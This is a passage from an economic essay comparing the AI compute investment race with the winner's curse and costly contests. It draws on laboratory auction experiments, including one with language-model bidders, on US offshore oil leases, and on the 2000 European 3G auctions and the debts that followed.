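Several companies will probably succeed. *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, compares the industry to cloud computing, which has room for several winners, but only those that can keep investing on a massive scale. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, but still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few companies dominate it. The race continues even with several winners, because companies in Tullock's model spend just as much when they divide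 the market as when one takes all of it. It matters more whether an extra dollar of spending brings in new customers or takes them from a rival. If the market grows because there is more compute to sell, much of the spending that looks wasteful is paying for ordinary growth.

The market could still tip towards one company. In the model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), this happens when a developer gathers user data faster than its old data loses value. Executives who expect this, or expect one lab to get far ahead by using AI to improve itself, are in something closer to an all-pay auction.

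Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, describes much the same trap as Buntz, but adds that overinvesting costs a large firm only money, while falling behind threatens its existence. This argument fits Microsoft or Alphabet better than a lab that could go bankrupt by overinvesting.

Much of the money goes to the sellers of chips, memory and power, who are in the position of Shubik's auctioneer. Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's monetary authority, said in May 2026 that the race had led to competition for scarce chips and energy and had raised the unit cost of compute, according to TechNode Global. If the supply of chips cannot grow quickly, companies that all double their budgets may get the same number of chips at twice the price. The BIS report warns that shortages also encourage companies to sign long compute commitments.

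This part of the build-out is close to a 3G auction, in which bidders compete for a limited supply of something whose value they have to guess. The build-out as a whole most resembles a Tullock contest in which the companies recover some of their spending, nobody knows the size of the prize, and the price of a chance to win rises as they buy more. The hyperscalers both buy chips and sell computing. Funcas points out that infrastructure providers earn revenue whichever AI model wins.

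### Telling the three readings apart

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) treats heavy spending as evidence of the profits companies expect. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capex in 2025 and were on course for about twice that in 2026, and they would risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grew to match. But companies may be spending some of this money to protect profits they already have, as Britain's mobile operators may have done in 2000. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) describes hyperscalers' capex as partly defensive in this way.

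The same paper proposes a payback test. A year's AI revenue should cover that year's share of the equipment's cost, the running costs and the return that investors require. Take a data centre that costs $60 billion, lasts six years and costs $5 billion a year to run, with investors requiring 10 percent. It needs $21 billion in revenue a year, made up of $10 billion for equipment, $5 billion for running costs and $6 billion for investors. If the chips last only four years, it needs $26 billion. A company may fail the test because it was too optimistic about demand or the life of its chips, but a sound investment can also fail through bad luck. The test is therefore most useful alongside other signs, several of which appear only years after the money is spent.

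| Sign | Mistaken optimism | Costly race | Sound investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts, checked later | Too high, especially at the heaviest spenders | About right | About right or too low |
| Main reason that executives give for spending | Sales they expect in future | Fear of losing customers or rank to rivals | Orders from customers who can pay |
| New data centres | Partly empty, or full only at cut prices | Full, but with thin profits | Full and profitable |
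| Payback test | Fails | Passes with little to spare | Passes comfortably |
| A spending limit that binds every rival | Companies oppose it | Companies would welcome it | Companies oppose it |
| Write-downs | Largest at the most optimistic companies | Small unless demand disappoints, then widespread | Small |

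## Experiments on overbidding and the record of oil lease auctions

In a laboratory auction, the experimenter knows what the item is worth, so it is clear whether the winner overpaid. Most of the direct evidence on the winner's curse therefore comes from experiments in which people bid small sums.

The jar-of-coins sale was the first of these experiments, but its result is less solid than its fame suggests. Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 auctions with between four and 26 bidders in each. The average student bid very cautiously, at only about 41 percent of the average estimate. Winning bids were below the true value in 22 of the 48 auctions, and a handful of wild bids produced much of the average loss. Students didn't bid less when they had more rivals, and a bigger group is more likely to contain someone reckless, so each extra bidder raised the winning bid by about 18 cents. Students got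 no results until the whole experiment was over, so they had no chance to learn.

### Practice helps, up to a point

Kagel and Levin gave their bidders that chance. They ran long series of cash auctions on the same model as the licence example, with a new true value each time. They told each bidder the lowest value the item could have, so anyone could avoid a loss by bidding that amount. After each auction, everyone saw all the bids and estimates, the true value and the winner's profit. Bidders started with some cash, and those who ran out had to leave.

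According to Kagel and Levin, beginners lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine auctions, when careful bidding would have earned them $1.90. About 40 percent went bankrupt. Overbidding was widespread, with 59 percent of all bids too high to break even on average.

In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) then tested people who had already taken part in at least one such experiment. In groups of three or four, these bidders made $4.32 per auction. In groups of six or seven, they lost 54 cents. That loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but careful bidders would have made $4.82 in the larger groups. The bidders bid higher because they had more rivals, which is a mistake when the item is worth the same to everyone.

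The experimenters also tried announcing the lowest private estimate before the bidding. This raised prices in the small groups, as it should when bidders are careful. In the large groups it cut the seller's revenue by $1.79 per auction, although careful bidders would have paid $1.78 more.

The table compares what winners earned with what they would have earned by bidding carefully. The size of the estimating errors differed between experiments, so the useful comparison is between the two figures in each cell.

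| Bidders' experience | Groups of 3 or 4 | Groups of 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.32, against $5.01 | −$3.75, against $2.76 |
| At least one earlier session | $4.32, against $7.48 | −$0.54, against $4.82 |
| At least two earlier sessions | $3.37, against $6.77 | $0.76, against $3.86 |

Even the most experienced bidders earned only half of the available profit in small groups and a fifth of it in large ones. Kagel and Levin (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, attribute the later profits partly to experience and partly to the worst bidders going bankrupt and dropping out.

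Beginners still overbid in ascending auctions, but they lost less. In groups of seven, they lost $1.80 per auction when they could watch one another drop out, compared with $3.75 when they submitted sealed bids.

Hansen and Lott objected that the bidders might have been gambling with the experimenters' money, like the poor bidders in Zheng's model. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all their bidders had enough cash to make such gambles unprofitable. The temptation to gamble should also be strongest in small groups, where a high bid is more likely to win, yet people overbid more in large ones. Lind and Plott repeated the experiment with subjects who had agreed to work off any losses by photocopying and running errands, and got much the same results.

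### Executives do no better than students

In 1989, Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested whether students lost money because they lacked business experience. They ran auctions with construction managers who bid for contracts for a living. The lowest offer won the right to supply something of uncertain cost, so the cursed winner was whoever had underestimated the cost the most. The managers lost money just as the students did.

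These managers presumably bid well enough at work to keep their firms in business. Cohen and Li suggest that the managers relied on rules of thumb for real contracts and failed to apply them in an unfamiliar setting. Harrison and List similarly found in 2005 that experienced traders mostly avoided the curse in their usual role but often suffered from it in an unfamiliar one. So a good record in one market is weak evidence that a company will bid well in a new one.

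### Reasoning about what winning would mean

A simpler game, which Samuelson and Bazerman introduced in 1985, shows more clearly where people go wrong. You want to buy a company that is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely. It would be worth 50% more to you. The owner knows the value and will accept any offer at least that high. What should you offer?

Most people offer between 50 and 75, reasoning that the company is worth 50 on average, and so 75 to them, so both sides can gain. But if you offer 60, the owner accepts only if the company is worth 60 or less to them. The companies you get are therefore worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to you, so you lose 15 on the average purchase. At any offer above zero, you lose on average a quarter of what you pay, so the best offer is zero.

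Buyers may overbid because they misjudge the seller. Charness and Levin tested this in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) by removing the seller. Their subjects named a bid and then picked one of 100 face-down cards with values from 0 to 99. If the bid was at least as high as the card, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the card's value. Average bids still ranged from 29 to 39 across the versions of the experiment, even with no seller to misjudge.

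They then simplified the game so that half the cards were worth 0 and the other half 99. The only sensible choices are to bid 0, which guarantees no loss, or to bid 99, which wins 49.50 or loses 99 with equal probability. Depending on the version, only 30 to 59 percent of bids were zero. When they described the same gambles to new subjects as plain lotteries, 39 out of 46 chose the safe one. So most people turn down the bad gamble when it is described to them, but they struggle to see that a bid is the same gamble, because they have to imagine that the bid has succeeded and work out what they would then know.

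People's bidding changed little over thirty rounds with each kind of card. The feedback was misleading, since about one successful bid in three made money. After a round in which they bought nothing, people raised their bids more often than they lowered them.

People might also offer too much because they enjoy winning. Holt and Sherman tested this in 1994 by changing the range of possible values so that ignoring the link between acceptance and value should make buyers offer too little. Suppose the company is worth between 100 and 200 to its owner. The best offer is 200, which the owner always accepts and which earns the buyer 25 on average. A buyer who misses that a higher offer also attracts better companies will offer only about 162. Cohen and Li report that Holt and Sherman's buyers did offer too much with some ranges and too little with others, and a love of winning would explain only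 the offers that were too high.

### Language models make the same mistake

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran auctions in which every bidder was a language model with instructions to maximize its expected profit. In the common-value auctions, the item was worth between 20 and 29, and each estimate could be wrong by up to 20 either way. They varied the number of bidders using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

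| Bidders | Winner's average profit | Winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% |

With seven bidders, the average price works out to about 30, more than the item could have been worth. A winner who bid its estimate would have lost 12 on average with four bidders and 15 with seven. The models bid well below their estimates, but still too high.

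The study is most useful for explaining why bidders overbid. GPT-4o had no cash balance to gamble with and was competing only for a number. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. It bid almost exactly as theory recommends when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it, but still made substantial errors when the item had the same unknown value for every bidder. This fits Charness and Levin's explanation, because doing the arithmetic of an auction takes a different skill from considering what winning would reveal about the item's value.

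The simulations are much weaker evidence about how companies behave. The models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up the mistake from people, and they are well behind the best models of late 2026. Shah and colleagues warn against using the simulations to estimate the size of human errors. They also compare GPT-4o's losses to human losses of $1.68 in auctions with four bidders and $3.68 in auctions with seven, but the human figures come from a different experiment, reported in Kagel and Levin's *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information* (1999). One bidder in each of those auctions knew the true value, and the losses were those of the other bidders, all beginners.

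Uncertainty doesn't always lead people to overbid. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares auctions in which the item's value is unknown with auctions in which the chance that it pays out is unknown. Bidders overbid in the first kind, as usual, but in the second they bid less than careful bidders would. An investment in a new technology involves both kinds of uncertainty, because the technology may not work, and if it does, nobody knows how much customers will pay. The laboratory results don't show which kind will influence an executive more.

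### What the oil leases earned

Oil leases are one of the few real cases in which outsiders can compare the bids with the results. The US government sold offshore drilling rights to the highest bidder, and drilling later showed what the tracts held. When Capen, Clapp and Campbell claimed in 1971 that the industry had earned poor returns "year after year", many economists doubted it because it implied that large companies kept repeating an expensive mistake. Several checked the records.

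Studies of oil lease auctions reached mixed conclusions. In 1983, Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated the returns on leases in the Gulf of Mexico and concluded that the bidding reflected "excessive enthusiasm" about how much oil the companies would find. In 1987, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied sales from 1954 to 1969 and found that companies had made money on average. Companies that bid their own estimates would have struggled to make money, so many must have been allowing for the curse, at least in part.

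The companies had not fully allowed for the winner's curse, though. According to Charness and Levin's summary of the 1987 study, most companies would have earned more if they had cut all their bids by the same proportion, and many would have earned hundreds of millions of dollars more. This is the mild form of the curse that Thaler describes.

On tracts that attracted seven or more bidders, the winners lost money on average. This looks like the laboratory result for large groups, but Hendricks and his co-authors preferred another explanation. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so companies probably expected about that many rivals. A company that understood the winner's curse and correctly allowed for four rivals would still have bid too much when eight turned up.

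A second pattern in the records is just as hard to interpret. A company that had already struck oil next to a tract knew far more about it than its rivals did, so in theory the rivals should have earned less on these tracts than on unexplored ones, where everyone was equally ignorant. Mead and his colleagues found that the rivals earned more. Kagel and Levin suggest that news of the nearby discovery had corrected everyone's over-optimism, much as announcing the lowest estimate did for the large groups in their experiments. The main alternative explanation is that companies accepted low returns on unexplored tracts because they would learn from drilling there which neighbouring tracts to buy next.

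Both explanations fit the same numbers, which is the usual problem with evidence from real sales. Economists have also reported signs of the curse in baseball salaries, book rights, company takeovers and the drafting of American football players. In most of these markets, outsiders do not know the bidder's estimate, how many rivals it expected or what else it hoped to gain.

### Learning when there is no precedent

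Oil companies could learn from experience because they bid on many tracts. *The Winner's Curse and Linkage*, a chapter of an economics textbook, points out that an oil company can compare its past estimates with what it found and correct its next estimate. The company does not need to understand the theory, as long as it keeps good records and the next tract is like the earlier ones.

Oil companies learn more slowly than Kagel and Levin's laboratory subjects, who saw the true value right after each auction, because a company has to drill first. By the time the results are in, the people who set the bid may have moved to another job. Companies also pay geologists well for estimates and may not like to admit how imprecise those estimates are. A geologist in Houston told one of the researchers that when the bidding department at a major oil company began reducing the estimates more and stopped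 winning tracts, the geologists, who loved to drill, raised their estimates. As at Atlantic Refining, the people setting the bids could not tell what the estimates meant because the adjustments were hidden.

People also tend not to apply what they learn in one setting to another. Bidders who had learned to make money against three rivals lost money again when they faced six. Dyer, Kagel and Levin concluded that the curse is probably strongest when a market is just starting up, and where bidders come and go too quickly to learn from experience.

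A phone company bidding for a 3G licence in 2000 was in that position. It could study earlier sales of mobile licences, but no one had yet sold 3G service to the public, so it had no past forecasts of 3G revenue to check. Buyers of AI computing have somewhat more evidence, since they order chips every year and can see what customers paid for the last batch. But those sales came from earlier models and much smaller data centres. The buyers also all learned from the same few years of rapid growth, when even a forecast that was too high could soon look right. Their record is therefore closer to one test of judgement than to the hundred separate tests an oil company gets from drilling a hundred tracts.

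## Did the 3G bidders of 2000 overpay?

When the British government opened the world's first 3G auction on 6 March 2000, the thirteen bidders had little to guide them on price. Four of them, BT, Vodafone, Orange and One 2 One, already ran mobile networks in Britain. They had originally paid only about £40,000 each for their licences, which the government had awarded by comparing business plans. According to Myers, the official forecast was that the auction would raise £1 billion to £3 billion.

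No company could win more than one of the five licences. Licences A and B were large, with 50% more of the most useful frequencies than C, D or E. Only newcomers could bid for A, so at least one of them was sure to win a licence. In each round, a company that did not hold the top bid on any licence had to raise the bid on one, use one of its few permitted pauses, or drop out. The auction would end when only five companies remained.

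Binmore and Klemperer report that the first bids totalled little more than £500 million. Nobody dropped out until round 94, when the cheapest licence passed £2 billion, and then five companies left almost together. Several had arranged funding only up to that amount. The other eight were still bidding in round 120. NTL Mobile was the last to give up. RCR Wireless (2000), a trade publication, described it as battling One 2 One for licence D. After round 150, on 27 April, the total stood at £22,477.4 million.

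Vodafone paid about £6 billion for licence B, and BT, Orange and One 2 One each paid about £4 billion for one of the small licences. TIW, a company mostly owned by Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, won licence A for about £4.4 billion. A was slightly bigger than B but cost £1.6 billion less, probably because the four existing operators could not bid for it.

In theory, the remaining bidders should have lowered their estimates of a licence's value when five rivals left at half the eventual price, but those rivals were all newcomers. They would have had to build networks and find customers from scratch, so a licence was worth less to them, and BT or Vodafone could learn little from their departure about its value to an existing operator.

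All five British winners paid in full within days, although the rules let them defer half. A winner that backed out would have lost a deposit of only £100 million, which Binmore and Klemperer thought far too small. The winners were not bidding with the idea that they could walk away, as some of the American start-ups in the C block auction may have been. Much of the money was borrowed, and investors knew it. While the auction was still running, the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded Vodafone, citing the cost of buying 3G licences across Europe.

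### Making a rival pay more

A company that knows what each licence is worth to it can follow a simple rule and bid in every round on the licence whose worth most exceeds its price. Börgers and Dustmann (2005) found in *Strange Bids* that several companies strayed far from this rule. Some seemed to change their minds dramatically during the auction about how much more a large licence was worth than a small one. Börgers and Dustmann knew of no compelling explanation.

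BT's bids were the main puzzle. Early on, BT kept the price of licence B a roughly fixed sum above the price of a small licence. Between rounds 99 and 112, it raised the gap to over £1.5 billion, so that B cost more than one and a half times as much as a small licence.

Klemperer (2002), in *Some Observations on the British and German 3G Telecom Auctions*, suggests that BT was trying to make Vodafone pay more for licence B. Analysts valued B's extra frequencies in two ways. Some thought that 50% more spectrum would carry 50% more traffic, so B was worth one and a half times as much as a small licence. Others thought that a company with a small licence could offer the same service by building more masts, so the extra value of B was only the fixed cost of those masts. Klemperer thinks that BT used something like the second method and guessed that Vodafone, which bid only on B, used the first.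 If so, BT could push up the price of B with little risk of having to buy it.

BT had two possible reasons to push up Vodafone's price. Vodafone would have less money left for the eight auctions still to come in western Europe, and investors would be less likely to conclude that Vodafone had got the better deal. BT said afterwards that it had done this on purpose. This is weak evidence, because a company that has just spent £4 billion has good reason to present its bidding as clever. Klemperer also allows that BT may have been revising its estimates as it watched the others bid.

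The German auction, which ran from 31 July to 17 August 2000, was also puzzling, and it cost the bidders more. The government offered twelve frequency blocks, and each winner could buy two or three, so there could be four, five or six winners. Seven companies bid. When Debitel dropped out, the price per head of population was 55 percent of the British price. The other six could have ended the auction then by taking two blocks each, but they kept bidding.

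In Germany, the two market leaders, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone's new subsidiary Mannesmann, kept bidding for a third block each, which meant driving out another company. Mannesmann ended several of its bids with the digit 6, which observers took as a hint that it would settle for six winners. Deutsche Telekom kept raising the price but gave up at 94 percent of the British level, with all six companies still in. Klemperer compares this to leaving a queue just before reaching the front. The auction raised €50.8 billion, about €20 billion more than the winners would have paid if the two leaders had stopped at the first opportunity.

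Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter argued that the leaders had taken a sensible gamble on driving out the sixth company and stopped when it failed. Klemperer replied that the odds of success were improving when they stopped. The two bidders most likely to drop out had quit the British auction at 94 and 100 percent of its final price, so the leaders gave up at about the point where a rival was most likely to leave.

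Their behaviour makes more sense if each was anxious not to look worse than the other. Suppose one leader cuts back to two blocks, while the other keeps bidding for three and drives out the sixth company. That leaves one block, which the government sells separately, probably to the leader that cut back. Say it fetches €4 billion. If the main bidding ended at €3 billion a block, the leader that cut back pays €10 billion for its three blocks and the other pays €9 billion, so neither wants to cut back first. If the main bidding ended at €5 billion, the leader that cut back pays €14 billion and the other pays €15 billion, so each wants to cut back first. Even a company that cares only about profit may have to bid this way if it suspects that its rival cares about how the two compare.

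Klemperer's evidence that managers thought like this is mostly anecdotal, and he mentions other possible causes, including the complexity of the rules, pressure from the stock market and the German government's majority stake in Deutsche Telekom. But if he is right, rivalry between managers explains part of what bidders paid in both countries, and that part had little to do with misjudging 3G, which makes it closer to a costly race than to the winner's curse.

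### Similar licences at very different prices

The licences were unusually easy to compare. According to the National Audit Office's *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001), governments across Europe had agreed to use the same range of frequencies and a common technical standard. Yet the prices differed enormously, as the figures in Klemperer (2002), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, show:

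| Country | Auction ended | Bidders | Licences for sale | Euros per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | April 2000 | 13 | 5 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | 6 | 5 | 170 |
| Germany | August 2000 | 7 | 4 to 6 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 6 | 5 | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 6 | 4 to 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland | December 2000 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | 3 | 4 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 3 | 4 | 45 |
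| Denmark | September 2001 | 5 | 4 | 95 |

The table shows that the British and German winners paid about 30 times as much per head as the Swiss winners for much the same thing. Klemperer thinks this mostly shows that the Swiss winners got a bargain, though it could also be read as evidence that the British and German winners were cursed. Britain's auction was the first, so nobody knew which newcomers were strong, and many of them bid. Everyone learned from it who was likely to win, so weaker companies stayed away from later auctions or teamed up with stronger ones.

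The Dutch government copied the British rules although it had five existing operators and five licences, which left newcomers little hope. Only one newcomer, Versatel, bid. It stopped after an existing operator, Telfort, sent it a letter threatening to sue for damages if it continued. The government raised less than €3 billion instead of the almost €10 billion it had forecast. In Switzerland, the number of bidders fell from nine to four in the week before the auction because the government let them merge their bids. Four bidders for four licences had no reason to compete, and they paid little more than the minimum price.

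The companies would apparently have paid much more. When the Swiss government tried to change the rules at the last minute, Swisscom, one of the eventual winners, threatened legal action. Swisscom's shares had jumped when the number of bidders fell to four. After allowing for movements in the wider market, the jump implied that investors expected the bidders to save €570 per head, plus or minus €320. Klemperer concludes that bidders in every country that held an auction in 2000 valued the licences at more than €300 per head.

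Some of Klemperer's evidence is less independent than it looks. The Dutch government based its forecast on the British result, and analysts elsewhere had seen that result too, so their high estimates may partly have reflected what the British winners had just paid. Klemperer had also advised on the British auction, which gave him a reason to prefer explanations that credited its design and blamed bad design elsewhere.

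Auction design explains little of the low prices in 2001, because by then companies thought the licences were worth far less. European telecom shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions, and by September 2001 they had fallen to less than a third of their level during the British auction. Analysts typically expected the 2001 auctions to raise about €50 per head. Denmark raised almost twice what most analysts expected, because its government asked for sealed bids and kept the number of bidders secret, which attracted a newcomer.

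Licence values fell further than sales forecasts because a company also has to pay for a network. If a company expects €100 of revenue per customer and €80 of network costs, the licence is worth €20 per customer. If it then lowers its revenue forecast by 10 percent, the licence is worth only €10, half as much.

### What other buyers would pay

The best-known evidence that the British winners had not overpaid is that one of them soon resold part of its licence at a profit. In July 2000, Hutchison sold 35 percent of its holding in TIW to KPN and NTT DoCoMo at a price that valued the licence at about £6 billion, compared with the £4.4 billion that TIW had bid in April. In May, France Telecom had also paid £6 billion more for Orange than Mannesmann had paid the previous October, even though Orange now had to pay about £4 billion for its licence.

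The resale is only weak evidence that the winners did not overpay. Vodafone had paid about £6 billion for a licence with the same amount of the most useful frequencies, so Hutchison's partners were paying roughly the going rate. Hutchison made a profit because only newcomers could bid for licence A, which had kept its price down. The sale does show that two more companies, with their own experts, were willing to pay as much as the winners had. But they may have been just as wrong about 3G, and they already knew the going rate from the auction.

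Some evidence predates the final bids, which makes it more independent. When prices in Britain were less than half their final level, a company planning to enter the German market said it would pay more than £5.5 billion for a similar licence there. One British winner claimed afterwards that it had predicted the final price to within 10 percent, though it had an obvious reason to say so.

### What share prices showed

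Another way to test for overpayment is to ask what investors thought. If a company pays £4 billion for a licence that investors think is worth £3 billion, its shares should lose about £1 billion in value when the news comes out. Researchers look for such losses with an event study. They first estimate how closely the company's shares usually follow the market. If the market's movement on a given day would normally mean a 1 percent rise in the shares, but they fall by 2 percent, the "abnormal return" is −3 percent.

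Cable, Henley and Holland (2002), in *Pot of gold or winner's curse?*, applied this method to the British auction, using three statistical techniques in case a few extreme days distorted the results. Some winners' shares did better than expected on the day and some did worse, and the same was true of the losers' shares. As a group, the winners' shares showed no lasting fall. The paper concluded that there was no systematic evidence of a winner's curse, and no case for regulators to treat the companies more leniently because they had overpaid.

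The test would have had trouble detecting even a large overpayment. Suppose Peter Bonfield of BT was right that the industry had spent £10 billion too much, and each winner bore a fifth of it. The £2 billion loss would have been about 3 percent of BT's market value at the end of May 2000 and about 1 percent of Vodafone's. Share price falls of that size are hard to tell apart from ordinary daily movements. Investors had also watched the bids rise in public for more than seven weeks, so the last day brought little news.

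Mackley (2008), in *European 3G auctions*, compared Germany's auction, in which the winners paid billions each, with Sweden's "beauty contest", in which the government picked winners on the quality of their plans. Sweden awarded four licences in December 2000 for a token fee and a small share of the winners' revenue. If the German winners had overpaid, their share prices should have fallen, while the Swedish winners should have enjoyed what Mackley calls a "winner's bounty". He reports evidence of a curse, at least in the short term.

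In his doctoral thesis, *3rd generation (3G) mobile telecommunication services* (2009), Mackley estimated each company's normal returns over a year of trading and then followed its shares from 30 days before each contest until 30 days after. Six of the nine German winners he studied had lower returns than expected on the day the auction ended. As a group, the winners fell behind the losers, were furthest behind after five to eight days, and caught up after about 20. The British winners had followed a similar path, although Cable and his colleagues did not think it amounted to a winner's curse.

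A temporary dip in share price is strange evidence of overpayment. A company that has wasted €2 billion does not get it back three weeks later, so its shares should stay down. Mackley considers whether investors overreacted and then corrected themselves, but thinks 20 days is too long for that. He argues that lasting effects are hard to detect because other news accumulates.

The Swedish results also give the theory little support. The losers' shares did worse than the winners' for the first 10 to 15 days, which is consistent with winning being something of a bounty, but the shares of four of the six winners fell on the day of the result. By Mackley's simplest method, the Swedish winners were 8.3 percent below the level implied by the market's movements after thirty days, compared with 4.7 percent for the German winners. The Swedish winners had paid almost nothing for their licences, so overpayment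 cannot explain their fall. Mackley suggests that investors had by then turned against 3G in general, partly because the networks would be expensive to build.

The comparison between German winners and losers also has problems. Deutsche Telekom's shares gained about €4 billion on the day the auction ended, while Vodafone's lost more than €11 billion, although the two companies had bought the same amount of spectrum at much the same price. Vodafone's loss also exceeded the average price of a German licence, about €8.5 billion, so other news or guesses about its future spending must have played a part. The losers are a poor comparison group because SBC and MCI WorldCom, two American companies with little at stake in Germany, accounted for about two-thirds of the group's value.

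Another approach is to compare the price of the licences with an estimate of their worth. Mackley describes a 2003 study by Basili and Fontini that valued the British licences as options, meaning that a company could choose whether to use its right to build a network. Basili and Fontini found that the government had collected slightly less than the licences were worth. Mackley objects that there is no reason to trust their estimate more than the bidders' own.

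### Overpaying in hindsight and overbidding at the time

Telecom shares were very expensive in the spring of 2000, which limits what any event study can show, because investors who were too optimistic about 3G would have approved of a price that was far too high. Mackley regards this as a strength of the method, because it separates two mistakes. A winner that paid more than investors thought the licence was worth may have suffered from the winner's curse. If the price matched what everyone thought the licence was worth, the winner may simply have shared a common error. The event studies can detect only the first mistake, and they found little of it in Britain and ambiguous signs of it in Germany.

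Later events are weak evidence that bidders made the first mistake. By August 2001, most analysts thought that the licences for which the Finnish company Sonera had paid €4 billion across Europe were worthless. But all the licences depended on the same market, so such losses do not show who bid carelessly. Bonfield also spoke with hindsight. Taken literally, his remark implies that the British licences were worth about £12.5 billion, which is still more than double the highest press forecast before the auction.

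The bidders had reasons for caution at the time. Technology shares fell sharply during the British auction, with little visible effect on the bidding, and the first 3G service in Britain was still almost three years away. Binmore and Klemperer, who advised the government, pressed for more rounds per day because they feared that bad news, such as a discovery that mobile phones were dangerous to health, would make the companies regret their bids before the auction closed.

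Myers blames several causes, including inexperience, fear of being shut out of the industry, uncertainty about what 3G would earn, and overconfident managers. The evidence fits shared optimism and fear better than a few unusually optimistic winners. The strict version of the winner's curse requires the winners to have been more optimistic than the companies they beat. But in Britain, all the losers stayed in until prices implied at least €300 per head, already several times the official forecast. NTL Mobile stayed in almost to the end, and a month later its part-owner France Telecom bought Orange, including its licence.

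## What the licence debts did to telecom companies

The companies that won 3G licences in 2000 paid for them largely with borrowed money, while also borrowing to buy other phone companies. BT's net debt (what it owed minus its cash) rose from £8.7 billion in March 2000 to £27.9 billion a year later. BT's *Rights Issue Prospectus* (2001), which asked shareholders for more money, lists licence prices of £4.03 billion in Britain, £5.13 billion in Germany and £267 million in the Netherlands. Together these equal about half of the new debt. BT spent about as much on takeovers, including £5.6 billion to buy out its partners in Viag Interkom, a German mobile operator.

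The mix differed at the two other giants, the former state monopolies of Germany and France:

| Company | Debt before | Debt after | Licences | Takeovers and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | £8.7 billion (March 2000) | £27.9 billion (March 2001) | £9.4 billion | About £9 billion |
| Deutsche Telekom | €42.3 billion (December 1999) | €62.1 billion (September 2000) | €14.6 billion | At least €8.9 billion |
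| France Telecom | €14.6 billion (December 1999) | €61.0 billion (December 2000) | Part of €14.3 billion, which also covers networks | €40.6 billion |

Deutsche Telekom spent more on licences than on takeovers in those nine months, although it had only begun to pay for VoiceStream, an American mobile operator. France Telecom borrowed mainly for takeovers, and Orange alone cost it €21.7 billion in cash. KPN, the former Dutch monopoly, had also bought a large stake in the German operator E-Plus, and at the end of 2001 it had to raise about €5 billion by selling new shares.

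Licence fees and takeovers are hard to separate completely. Part of what France Telecom paid for Orange, for example, was for Orange's British 3G licence. BT agreed the price of its partners' shares in Viag Interkom in August 2000, the month of the German auction, when the value of any mobile operator depended on the same hopes for 3G. A company that was too optimistic about mobile data would have overpaid for both licences and takeovers.

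BT's *Annual Report and Form 20-F 2002* (2002) attributes the telecom industry's rising debt "in large part" to the cost of 3G licences. BT's own figures support only about half of that explanation, and it was easier for a board to blame an auction for the debt than to blame its own takeovers.

### Paying the debt down

BT first planned to raise money by selling minority stakes in its mobile business and in Yell, its directories business, on the stock market. By the spring of 2001 investors had little appetite for telecom shares, so BT turned to its existing shareholders. It offered them three new shares for every ten they held, at 47 percent below the market price, and raised £5.9 billion in the largest issue of its kind in British history. It also halted its dividend, which had cost £1.4 billion the year before. It sold Yell for about £2 billion and its Japanese and Spanish stakes to Vodafone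 for £4.8 billion.

BT was under pressure to act quickly. Its interest bill had risen from £382 million to £1.3 billion in a year. The Treasurer's *Success by Rights for BT* (2001) reports that bondholders were pressing it to cut its debt and that credit downgrades were making short-term borrowing harder.

In November 2001 BT split off its mobile business as mmO2 and gave the shares to its own shareholders. According to BT's *3rd Quarter Results*, mmO2 made up about 22 percent of the old group's value on the first day of trading. The whole group had been worth about £28 billion earlier that month, so investors valued mmO2 at only £6 billion to £7 billion, including its customers, its existing networks and the licences that had cost £9.4 billion. BT's accounts had put mmO2's net assets at £19.4 billion.

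France Telecom took longer to get its debt under control and came close to breaking its lenders' conditions. Between October 2001 and July 2002, Standard & Poor's cut its credit rating from A− to BBB−, one step above junk. Some of its bonds paid more interest whenever the rating fell, and the company expected the downgrades to add €264 million to its interest bill in 2003.

A €15 billion bank facility set a second limit, under which France Telecom's net debt could be no more than 5 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) at the end of 2002, and no more than 4.5 times at the end of 2003. In 2002 the company had EBITDA of €14.9 billion and net debt of €68.0 billion, a ratio of about 4.6. This met the 2002 limit, but the same ratio a year later would have breached the limit and allowed the banks to demand early repayment.

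The French state owned most of France Telecom, and S&P's *France Telecom* (2002) calls the state's support a major reason for the company's investment-grade rating. Tech Monitor argues that the company could buy so many others only because the state guaranteed its survival. Lenders who expect a government rescue have little reason to charge for risk, so France Telecom may have borrowed on terms like those that let the poorest bidder win in Zheng's model. Its chairman, Michel Bon, left in September 2002, and his successor, Thierry Breton, announced 7,500 job cuts in France.

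### What the companies wrote off

A company writes down an asset when it decides the asset is worth less than its accounts show. About five weeks after taking full control of Viag Interkom, BT wrote off £3 billion of the £5 billion it had paid above the value of Viag Interkom's identifiable assets.

Deutsche Telekom lost €24.6 billion in 2002, after write-downs of €21.4 billion. Converge Digest's *Deutsche Telekom Reports Record Loss* attributes €18 billion of the write-downs to T-Mobile USA, formerly VoiceStream. Marketing Week's *Deutsche Telekom reports loss* says the company also wrote €2.2 billion off 3G licences. Licences made up only about a tenth of the write-downs, although they had caused most of the company's new borrowing in 2000. The small write-down doesn't prove that the licences were good purchases, because a company writes an asset down only when its managers lower their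 forecasts for it.

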